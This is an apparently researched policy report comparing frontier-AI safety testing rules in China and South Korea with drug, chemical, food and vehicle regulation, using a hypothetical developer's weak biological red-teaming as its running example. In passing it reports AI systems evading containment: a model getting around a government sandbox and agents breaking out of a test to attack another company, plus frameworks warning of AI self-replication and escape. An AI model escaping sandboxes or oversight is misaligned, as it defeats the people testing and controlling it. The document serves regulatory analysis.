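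These requirements do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the July amendments, explains that the amendments delayed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. A company selling hiring software built on a frontier model therefore has another year before it must certify that software, but the AI Office already supervises the developer of the underlying model.

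## What follows a failed assessment in China or a poor report in South Korea?

In China a company must usually complete a safety assessment before it can offer the public a chatbot. Neither the United States nor the EU requires this for general-purpose models. The Chinese assessment has public numerical pass marks, but it mostly tests for illegal or offensive content. South Korea lets companies release their models first. Its science ministry receives a report on how companies handled the risks of their largest models, and can then order corrections.

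### How a Chinese chatbot gets its number

China's rules come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with six other agencies. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice covers most public chatbots. The Measures do not apply to a company that develops a model or uses it internally without offering it to the public in mainland China.

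The company has to file twice. As Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*, it files its algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service itself with the provincial CAC. An app that merely calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a simpler registration, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*

Filing under Article 17 works much like pre-market approval, although the article doesn't mention approval, set a deadline for officials or list grounds for refusal. A live service must display its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, so a company that has not received one cannot openly launch. If officials take months to answer, the company has to delay the launch.

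The number of services that had completed filing rose from 796 at the end of February 2026 to 988 at the end of June. The CAC does not appear to publish a count of refusals. Companies routinely consult the provincial office before they apply, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy, so there may be few formal refusals. Officials can ask for changes at that stage, and a company that wants to launch will probably make them. This consultation is quick and lets reviewers raise concerns that no rule mentions, but it leaves the company without a written decision to challenge.

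### The pass marks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets the current pass marks. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing. Some of the companies that take the test helped draft the standard, including Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud businesses, Baidu and DeepSeek.

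| What the assessor checks | Minimum material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | A bank of 2,000 questions, with at least 1,000 drawn for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of 500, with at least 300 drawn | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of 500, with at least 300 drawn | The model refuses no more than 5% |
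| Training data | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data checked by software, for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable in the human check and 98% in the software check |

Without the limit on refusals, a model could do very well by refusing every question. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid all political questions.

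Of the standard's 31 risks, eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including pornography and inciting subversion, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, defamation and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The list has no category for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or models escaping human control. A tester could include a question about making a pathogen under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard does not require one.

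The pass marks also apply to overall averages, which can hide failures concentrated in one category. As few as 50 of the 2,000 content questions may cover terrorism, so a model that failed all 50 and passed the rest would still score 97.5%. Similarly, as few as 20 of the 500 questions that a model should refuse may cover terrorism, so a model that answered all 20 could still refuse 96% and pass. An alert official might object, but would not have to under the pass marks.

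Companies carry out the assessment themselves or hire outsiders to do it, and they can write their own question banks. The standard allows them to make a model safer by training it against a bank of risky questions and then testing it again. This is sensible, but if the final test uses similar questions, a good score may show only that the model has learned to answer those kinds of questions. The standard also requires companies to update the banks monthly, which helps a little.

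### The 300 attempts in China

Suppose the invented developer wanted to launch its model in China. Its 300 plain requests for biological help meet the refusal test's minimum sample size, and the model refused all of them, exceeding the 95% threshold. The developer could also have passed without asking any questions about biology. The test method does not require anyone to rephrase a request, persist after a refusal or retrain the model, so the weaknesses that concern the reviewers would not violate the standard.

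The pass marks would matter more if skilled red-teamers had obtained usable help in 60 of 300 attempts. If those 300 requests made up the refusal sample, the model would have refused only 80% and failed. The developer could not reply that it considered the risk acceptable, though it might under the EU Code.

But a model that helped in 15 of 300 attempts would pass the same test. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for insults but is far too high for pathogens, because someone who tried 20 times, with an independent 5% chance each time, would have about a 64% chance of getting help at least once. China's standard uses the same limit for every kind of question the model should refuse, though regulators could set a much stricter one for weapons than for insults.

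### Frontier risks are mostly in guidance

Chinese officials do worry about catastrophic risks. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the 2024 predecessor of the standard, told providers to watch for long-term risks. In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a safety framework warning that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version in 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

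The TC260 committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. In its preface, the framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development may outrun human foresight and control. It also warns of automated cyberattacks, sets out principles for grading risks, and includes a long appendix on managing AI agents. Also in September, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had warned about the risks of combining AI with biology.

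These frameworks are guidance and do not change the pass marks for filing. More specific work has begun on AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling agent developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. A standards body has mapped 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But a state-led safety benchmark announced in July was aimed at concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

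The gap matters because Chinese models can now misbehave in the ways the frameworks describe. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sandbox in which Britain's AISI was testing it. A test made up of questions about content would not reveal that ability, no matter how high the pass mark.

### What Chinese regulators can do after launch

Under the Interim Measures, officials can inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

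The Measures contain no fines of their own. Under Article 21, officials first apply other laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue for serious violations. Where those laws do not cover the problem, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or set a deadline for corrections. If the company refuses to make the corrections, or the case is serious, officials must order it to suspend the service.

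Poor biology test results do not obviously violate a privacy or data law, so the hypothetical developer would more likely face a correction order, backed by possible suspension, than a large fine. For a company whose business is in China, suspension is the more serious threat.

The CAC uses its powers against large developers. It announced an investigation of AI applications in April 2026 and published the first results in July, naming Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek among others, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security* (2026). The investigation covered data security and harmful content, much as the pre-launch test does.

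### South Korea asks for a report

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for frontier models came after the EU's, which had applied since August 2025, although officials described the Korean duties as a world first, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the duties cover systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. California's threshold is about the same. The draft of the detailed safety rules added risk-based criteria, as Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains, so computing power alone may not decide whether a model is covered.

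A company with a covered system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, prepare for incidents, and submit the results to South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT. It does not have to wait for the ministry's approval. If officials find a violation, they can order the company to correct it or suspend the service. They can also inspect the company's premises and compel it to hand over data, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*.

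South Korea's fines are small. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* puts the maximum at 30 million won, about $20,000, and lists three grounds: failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative when the law requires a foreign company to have one, and ignoring a corrective order. A poor safety report is not one of them, so a company can be fined over weak testing only if the ministry notices the problem and issues an order, and the company then disobeys it.

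Even then the company would not have to pay yet, because the ministry has deferred fines until 22 January 2027. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

The penalty for defying a suspension order is the same $20,000 fine, and obeying the order could cost a company far more. Most large companies would probably obey anyway, because open defiance would harm their standing with customers and the government. The ministry relies on that concern for reputation, much as Britain's AISI does, but unlike AISI it can point to a legal duty.

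This leniency is deliberate. The ministry emphasises a "minimum regulation" approach, according to the US International Trade Administration. Critics say the act has too little substance. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) objects that the act burdens companies with reporting procedures when it should judge how their systems perform. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, calls the act "largely an empty shell" and expects serious oversight to come from privacy law. 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that ten months after the act took effect, critics still found it unclear who owed which duties. They also complained that it lacked adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

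Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in 2025, has no fines and relies on official guidance and the threat of bad publicity. Under the act, reviewers could investigate the 300 attempts and advise the developer to test again, but they could not stop the release.

### A pass mark or an order?

The Korean ministry could respond to the 300 attempts more directly than a Chinese assessor following the standard. It could find that having amateurs type plain questions was not a real assessment of the risk, and order the developer to bring in skilled attackers, a power the EU AI Act does not clearly give the Commission. If the developer had openly reported 60 successes, the ministry could cite the developer's duty to reduce risks and demand a biology filter. In either case, the developer could argue that it had done what the law required, and people would be using the model during the dispute, which there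 is no pass mark to settle.

China's approach avoids most of that argument. A company knows the pass marks in advance, and officials do not have to prove dishonesty or define a good test. The filing requirement also applies to services offered to the public regardless of model size, so a small model trained for biology could need to file in China while falling below South Korea's threshold. But officials can rely on the pass marks only for dangers that the standard's questions already cover. To deal with a new danger, they would have to revise the standard or press the company informally.

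Fixed rules might work better for frontier risks if they governed the testing as well as the score. A standard could turn the EU Code's promises of qualified testers and enough time into fixed minimums. It could also require an attempt to retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The invented developer would fail all three requirements. China already has a procedure that could enforce such a standard before launch. South Korea could put similar requirements in its detailed safety rules, but a developer that ignored them could still release its model and wait for an order.

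## How do drug, chemical and food laws treat inadequate test data before sale?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States, and it may refuse solely because the company tested the drug badly. A South Korean AI developer, by contrast, can put a model on sale and wait for officials to object. American chemicals law used to let a company start producing a new substance if officials said nothing for 90 days. A company that adds a new ingredient to food may never have to tell the FDA. Officials have worked with these laws for decades, so there is a record of what happens when test data are inadequate.

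### Stopping a drug trial

A drug company must send the FDA an application before it tests a new drug on people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the company may start the trial 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. It still needs the agency's approval to sell the drug.

The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order to delay a trial or suspend one already under way. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds, which include an unreasonable and significant risk to volunteers. The FDA can also impose a hold if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk, so officials can stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous. Other grounds are a misleading or materially incomplete brochure for the trial's doctors and, in later trials, a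 design that clearly cannot answer the study's question.

FDA officials normally try to settle the problem with the company before putting a trial on hold, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. They can impose a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to review the answer. The trial stays on hold until the agency says it may proceed.

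Officials sometimes err on the side of caution when they use this power. In January 2011 the FDA put a full hold on a trial of a hormone for pregnant women, after warning the drug's manufacturer about violations at its plant. According to *17-Hydroxyprogesterone caproate to prolong pregnancy after preterm rupture of the membranes*, the manufacturer had prepared the trial's doses in a separate facility, and an independent laboratory had found them sterile, pure and stable. The trial ended early, with 12 women enrolled.

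No AI regulator has a clear equivalent of the clinical hold. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, lawyers disagreed about whether the European Commission's powers covered an unreleased model. An official with a power similar to the clinical hold could have suspended further tests of that kind until OpenAI explained how it would contain the agents.

### How the FDA refuses a drug

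About three-quarters of drugs that enter clinical trials never get past them, according to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, a comparison of food and drug law. For the rest, the company applies for approval, often submitting hundreds of thousands of pages of data.

The company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which means adequate and well-controlled studies. eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* requires researchers to state their aims and methods of analysis, compare the drug with a control such as a placebo, and limit bias, usually by assigning patients at random and hiding who got which treatment. Uncontrolled studies can support a claim that a drug works but cannot be its only basis.

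The FDA's grounds for refusal cover all four ways in which an AI developer's results can fall short:

| Complaint | When the FDA may refuse a drug |
|---|---|
| Missing results | There is too little information to tell whether the drug is safe |
| Misleading results | The application contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or does not explain why the company left out a study |
| Weak tests | The company did not run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to safety |
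| Alarming results | The tests show that the drug is unsafe |

The FDA may also refuse to approve a drug if the results fail to show that it is safe, so the company bears the burden of proof. No AI law in force lets a reviewer keep a general-purpose model off the market on all four grounds.

Under a rule like this, a reviewer could turn down the invented developer because 300 plain requests by amateurs are not an adequate test. She would not have to show that the model can help anyone make a pathogen. She could also refuse if the developer had left out 40 successful attempts without explaining why, and she would not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive her.

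The agency refuses an application by sending a complete response letter, which describes the specific deficiencies it found and, where possible, recommends ways to fix them. The company can then resubmit, which usually starts a new review of two or six months. It can also withdraw the application or ask for a hearing, and may eventually go to court. In a similar letter to the invented developer, a regulator might ask for tests that use trained biologists, persist over many messages and try to retrain the model to stop refusing. By contrast, the letter the Commerce Department sent Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 did not describe the flaw.

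### How often a refusal leads to a better application

From 2000 to 2012, companies first applied for FDA approval of 302 drugs with active ingredients new to the American market. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt. It later approved 71 of the other 151, with a median delay of 435 days after the first failure, bringing the total approved to 73.5%.

Many of the failures concerned how the company had tested the drug. In 24 of the 151 unsuccessful applications, reviewers were unsure that the company had chosen the right dose. In 20, the trial had measured something that did not adequately reflect a meaningful benefit to patients. Safety problems were about as common among drugs that later won approval (52%) as among those that never did (54%). Doubts about whether the drug worked were much more common among drugs that never won approval (76%) than among those that later did (39%).

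These figures suggest that companies can often answer a safety objection if they have a reason to keep working on it. But 435 days is a long time in AI, and a developer facing that delay would probably drop the application and submit its next model instead, perhaps without fixing the original test.

### Publishing the refusals

For most of its history, the FDA kept these letters confidential and left companies to describe them to investors. In 2015, FDA staff reported that companies' press releases covered only 14% of the statements in a set of 61 letters.

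In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024. That September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly. It stopped publishing them in April 2026, after the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition for an unnamed drug company. The firm argued that companies should have more say in what the FDA disclosed, and that the agency should fully redact confidential information.

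The FDA posted 14 more drug rejection letters on 10 July, days after confirming to the trade publication Fierce Biotech that it had paused its transparency policy. It has also proposed a rule to make publication easier and asked Congress for explicit authority, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026). The dispute suggests that legislators who want the public to see why a reviewer objected to an AI model should say so in the statute, because a company can otherwise challenge each disclosure as a breach of confidence.

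### Makena stayed on sale for 12 years

The FDA has much less control after it approves a drug. Makena was a weekly injection of the hormone used in the 2011 trial that the agency put on hold. Doctors gave it to women who had previously had one premature baby, to reduce the risk of another.

*Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate* reports that in Makena's original trial, 36.3% of treated women gave birth before 37 weeks, against 54.9% of women who got a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear, but the trial did not show that the babies were healthier. In February 2011 the FDA gave Makena accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition on early signs of benefit. In return, the company had to complete a larger trial to confirm that the drug helped newborns.

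The larger trial enrolled about 1,700 women, nearly four times as many as the first. According to FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*, the results, which came out in 2019, showed that the drug had neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health in the trial.

Getting Makena off the market took another four years. According to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023), the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company that held Makena's approval asked for a hearing nine days later. The agency granted the request in August 2021 and held the hearing in October 2022, after a year of arguments over documents, questions and the choice of expert advisers. By then Covis, which had bought the company, agreed that the larger trial had not confirmed a benefit to newborns, but argued that the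 trial had enrolled too many women at low risk. The advisers voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show the drug worked.

Fortune (2023) reports that Covis repeatedly tried to keep selling Makena while it ran more studies. The FDA withdrew approval on 6 April 2023, but it could do little about the doses already in doctors' offices and pharmacies, and it acknowledged that some doctors might use them up.

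The company was still formally required to show that its drug worked, but because the drug was already approved, the company could keep selling it during the withdrawal procedure. If the same evidence had arrived before approval, the FDA could have sent a letter and waited while the drug stayed off the market. In December 2022, Congress tried to fix this by changing the withdrawal procedure and letting the FDA require companies to start their confirmatory trials before approval, but the new procedure did not apply to cases already under way.

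An AI law that let developers release a model before finishing its safety tests would face the same problem. It would need to set a date when permission to sell ends unless the developer has submitted satisfactory test results.

### When silence let a chemical through

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to have the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) look for "unreasonable risks" in industrial chemicals (Yen and Bowers, 2021, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). A company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical. If the agency raised no objection within 90 days, the company could begin production.

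According to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, the company had to hand over any safety data it had but did not have to generate any. Most notices contained no test data. A company could start production after 90 days without looking for problems, but if it looked and found one, it had to report it.

The EPA could generally demand tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people would be exposed to a lot of it. The risk finding was hard to make without the data that the tests would provide. For chemicals already on the market, the EPA also had to write a formal rule for each demand, which could take years. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when its reviews began.

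Banning a chemical was even harder. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of an asbestos ban that the EPA had spent ten years preparing. The judges held, among other things, that the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* says that under the old law, the EPA blocked or restricted new chemicals every year, though it let most through. Toxic-Free Future campaigns for stricter rules, so its admission that the old law stopped some chemicals carries some weight. Reviewers could often guess a chemical's danger from its resemblance to known ones and persuade the company to accept limits. Reviewers of AI models have less evidence to guess from, since a new model can have abilities that its predecessors lacked.

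### What the 2016 reform changed

In 2016 Congress reversed the default by requiring the EPA to make a finding on each new chemical before production starts. EPA (2016) wrote that this "changed the fundamental nature" of its review. Under procedures later updated by EPA (2024), the agency can make one of five findings. One is that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. Another is that the agency lacks the information to judge, in which case it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until it knows more.

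Congress also let the EPA demand tests by order, without writing a rule or first finding a risk. The agency must still explain why it needs the data.

This approach has led to delays. At a House hearing in 2026, Wise White, speaking for the American Chemistry Council, said that more than 80% of active reviews had passed the 90-day deadline and 60% had lasted over a year. Woodruff, a critic of the industry's proposals, replied that the EPA had approved the "overwhelming" majority of new chemicals since 2016. JD Supra's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA* reports both statements. Both may be right, which would mean that many harmless chemicals are waiting a long time for approval.

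Companies want Congress to deal with the delays. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* suggests "deemed approvals" when the EPA fails to act, which would bring back much of the old default. A draft bill before the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) would instead match the length of the review to the risk, so that the EPA reviews familiar chemistry faster. The bill's approach seems better because it does not reward a company when the regulator is short of staff.

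The bill's sponsors had hoped to use the renewal of the EPA's authority to charge review fees as a chance for reform. Congress extended that authority in a stopgap spending law in September 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

### Europe's "no data, no market" rule

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, dates from 2006 and makes companies responsible for producing data. Under an article titled "No data, no market", anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Larger quantities require more tests.

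The rule is less strict than it sounds because the agency initially checks only that a new registration is complete. It has about three weeks to do this, and if it raises no objection, the company may start. By law, officials must not assess the quality or adequacy of the data at this stage, so a bad study can pass as long as it is filed in the right place.

Officials check the quality of the data later, in what the law calls a compliance check, while the company keeps selling. They originally had to check at least 5% of registrations in each size class, a figure the EU later raised to 20%. By the end of 2023 the agency had checked about 15,000 registrations, roughly a fifth of those that required full data. It concentrates on files it suspects have gaps, and after these checks it has usually demanded more information.

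The demand takes time because the chemicals agency drafts a decision, the company comments, and the member states can propose changes. The company then gets a deadline, which may be years away if it needs to run long animal studies. If the company misses the deadline, the agency cannot fine it and has to rely on national authorities to act.

REACH is therefore good at getting companies to file something, but how well it deals with weak data depends on how many files officials can read. The AI Office has the same problem.

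### Food ingredients nobody has to mention

A new food additive needs the FDA's approval, but in 1958 Congress exempted ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). A company can decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies, and it can choose whether to send the FDA a notice explaining why.

If the company sends a notice, the FDA normally replies within 180 days. It may say that it has no questions, or that the notice does not give a sufficient basis for the claim. A company that expects the second answer can ask the FDA to stop its evaluation. The agency then records that it stopped at the company's request, and the company can keep selling because it was never required to send a notice.

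In 2014, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, reported that a company had withdrawn its notice for theobromine, a stimulant found in cocoa, after FDA staff questioned whether people would consume more than the safe amount. The group still found theobromine among the ingredients of foods on sale.

Selling after a withdrawal carries a legal risk. If the ingredient is not generally recognised as safe, it is an unapproved additive, and the FDA can act against food that contains it. But officials first have to notice the ingredient and show that it lacks that status. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish. The seller suspected tara flour, an ingredient the FDA had never evaluated. The agency did not conclude that it was an unapproved additive until 2024.

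Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA in March 2025 to look into stopping companies from clearing their own ingredients in private. Members of Congress also introduced bills, and Akin Gump's *A New Recipe for GRAS?* called the past year's push for reform the most significant in more than two decades.

In August 2026 the FDA proposed to make the notices compulsory. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) notes several exceptions, including one for ingredients whose notices the agency has already accepted. Companies could use a shorter form for ingredients already on sale. The FDA is taking comments until 9 December 2026, according to its *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026). Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* calculates that companies would have to comply about 20 months after a final rule.

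Under the proposal, the FDA would learn what is in the food supply but could not keep an ingredient off the market while reviewing it. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* points out that companies could sell an ingredient even before sending the notice. The firm also expects a serious legal challenge. A company that ignored the duty to notify would face a mild response, even though it had kept its safety evidence from the regulator. The FDA would treat the failure as one factor in choosing which ingredients to investigate, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026).

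### Who has to make the case?

These laws differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof, what happens if the reviewer does not respond, and whether the reviewer can get new data.

| Law | Who must make the case | If the reviewer is silent | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | The company | No sale | No approval until the company supplies it |
| US chemicals before 2016 | The EPA | Production after 90 days | Hard to demand without evidence of risk or wide exposure |
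| US chemicals now | The EPA must reach a finding, but doubt leads to restrictions | No production | By order |
| EU chemicals | The company must file data; officials must find its faults | Sale after about three weeks | By decision, while sales continue |
| US food ingredients (GRAS) | The company decides for itself; the FDA must prove it wrong | Sale continues | The company can withdraw its notice |

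China's filing system comes closest to drug approval, since the company must show that its chatbot meets the pass marks before launch. However, the company writes its own test questions, which the FDA would not let a drug company do. The EU AI Act is closer to the old American chemicals law in one respect, because the Commission needs evidence of risk before it can demand a safeguard. The Commission is in a better position than the EPA was, because it can test the model itself.

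The comparison with drugs fails mainly because AI has no settled test. Scientists spent decades working out what makes a clinical trial convincing before the FDA wrote those standards into its rules. Nobody can yet describe a study that would show a model cannot help make a pathogen. People who want to misuse a model will also look for whatever its testers missed, whereas drug trials don't have to deal with patients trying to make the drug harmful.

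If a law required AI developers to prove safety without saying how, a cautious reviewer could always ask for one more test, and a developer could never be sure of having done enough. Fixed minimum testing requirements, such as those China or South Korea could adopt, would reduce that problem. The developer would then have to show that it had tested properly, which is easier than proving safety.

### What should silence mean?

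The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 resembles the old 90-day rule for chemicals, except that the order gives officials no power to object. The EU Code resembles the FDA's food proposal because the report can arrive on the day of release, so reviewers read it while people are already using the product.

Requiring approval before sale is harder for AI because models change so often. A drug's molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it, but a developer may adjust its model every week, and a reviewer who needed months for each version could not keep up. Chemicals law offers a partial solution. The EPA can require a new notice when a company puts a known chemical to a significant new use, without reviewing every batch. An AI law could likewise require a new review when a developer removes a safeguard or a model gains a dangerous ability. But a small amount of retraining can make a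 model stop refusing harmful requests, so the size of a change does not reliably show how much it matters.

The case for requiring approval is stronger for open-weight models than for models a company can switch off. Leftover doses of Makena would eventually run out or expire, but downloaded copies of a model's weights can be used indefinitely.

### Getting the missing tests

The FDA rarely has to force a drug company to run another study before approval, because the company cannot sell its drug until the agency is satisfied with the data. South Korea's ministry can order an AI developer to test again, much as the EPA now can with a chemical company, but the developer may already be selling its model and the fine for refusing is small.

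America's voluntary AI testing most resembles the food notices. An AI developer or food company that dislikes how a review is going can stop cooperating and release its product. But the FDA can still declare the food company's ingredient illegal, while no law gives CAISI a similar power over AI models.

Reviewers of AI safety tests have an easier job in one way, because new tests can take less time. Makena's confirmatory trial took about nine years, and an animal study for a chemical can take two or more, but evaluating a model can take only weeks. Ordering the hypothetical developer to repeat its 300 attempts with skilled attackers might delay it by a month or two, provided it could find the attackers. But the results would go out of date faster than a drug trial's, so the reviewer would need the power to require new tests when the model changed.

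## What can regulators do once a car or aircraft is already in use?

A company can sell a new car in the United States before any official has checked that it is safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards, the manufacturer declares that its cars meet them, and the agency looks for problems afterwards. Airliners need approval first, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves much of the testing to the companies that build them. In both industries, regulators often learn that the tests were inadequate only after the product is in use.

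### How a car gets recalled

American carmakers certify their own cars, a system called self-certification. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the law requires them to take "reasonable care" when they do so, and requires NHTSA to state each standard in objective terms. American AI developers also test their own products, but no federal standard sets the result a model must achieve.

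NHTSA can also act against a defect that poses an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one, even if the car meets every safety standard. To find such defects, it reviews complaints from the public, which numbered about 20,000 in the first three months of 2026, and the reports of deaths, injuries and warranty claims that manufacturers have to file.

According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), when a pattern looks serious, investigators open a preliminary evaluation and send the manufacturer questions. If they need more information, they move to an engineering analysis, in which they can test the part in the agency's laboratory. If they find enough evidence of a defect and the company still has not acted, they can send a letter requesting a recall.

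A company that refuses the request faces the formal procedure in the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. NHTSA makes an initial decision that the defect exists, publishes a notice and gives the company the information behind the decision. The company and anyone else with an interest can then argue against it. If NHTSA still finds a defect, it must order the company to notify owners and remedy the problem, and the Justice Department can go to court to enforce the order.

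The procedure rarely gets that far, because manufacturers must themselves report a safety defect within five working days of when they knew, or should have known, about it. NHTSA (2026) counted 997 recalls in 2025, of which manufacturers began 874 without the agency's influence. But the 123 recalls that the agency did influence covered 15.8 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, just over half the year's total.

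None of the 123 was an order. NHTSA's recall order in April 2026 was its first in decades, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* (2026). Before then, even when the agency reached an initial decision, the company typically agreed to a recall or some other settlement.

Both sides have reasons to settle. The company avoids a public finding that its product could kill people, and the agency avoids a court case it might lose. Carscoops reports that NHTSA won eight contested recall cases but lost the two most recent, in 1987 and 1998. A contested case can also take years. Sidley notes that another air bag dispute, in which NHTSA published a supplemental initial decision in 2024, was still pending when the April order came out.

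### The recall that NHTSA did order

The April order concerned replacement air bag inflators marked with the name of a Chinese manufacturer, DTN. Twelve had burst in crashes since May 2023 and fired metal into the driver's compartment, killing ten people and severely injuring two, according to NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Contain a Safety Defect*. The agency opened its formal investigation in October 2025 and issued the final order just over six months later.

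DTN replied that the inflators might be counterfeit. NHTSA said the parts were dangerous whoever had made them. It ordered every manufacturer and importer of the inflators to recall them and banned anyone from selling them.

The ban may help, but a recall probably won't. Somebody apparently imported the inflators illegally, and repair shops put most of them into cars that had already been in a crash. NHTSA had the power to order a recall and good evidence for one, but it could not find the inflators. Its *What to Know* says that "a traditional recall is unlikely" because nobody has a list of the affected cars.

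### The Cruise crash

The closest precedent for a dispute over a frontier model involves a car driven by an AI system. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had given it one permit to test driverless cars and another to deploy them commercially.

On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

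Cruise met DMV and highway patrol officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

Cruise said at the time that it had shown the DMV the full video. A law firm that the company later hired found that employees had planned to play the video without explaining it, that poor internet connections had interfered with it in some meetings, and that nobody had told the officials about the dragging. Cruise may not have intended to cut the footage, but its staff knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and did not mention it.

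Cruise gave federal officials at NHTSA the complete video on 3 October, but the written report it filed later that day, which NHTSA requires after such crashes, left out the dragging. The fuller report due after ten days also left it out, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise disclosed the dragging in an updated report the following month, and maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith.

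An AI developer could do the same by sending reviewers thousands of test transcripts with a summary that omits the worst one. Cruise's case suggests that handing over the raw evidence does not excuse a false summary.

### What stopped the robotaxis

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended both driverless permits. The two main reasons it gave for suspending the commercial permit were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Either would have been enough under the state's rules, so the DMV did not need to prove that Cruise had meant to deceive anyone.

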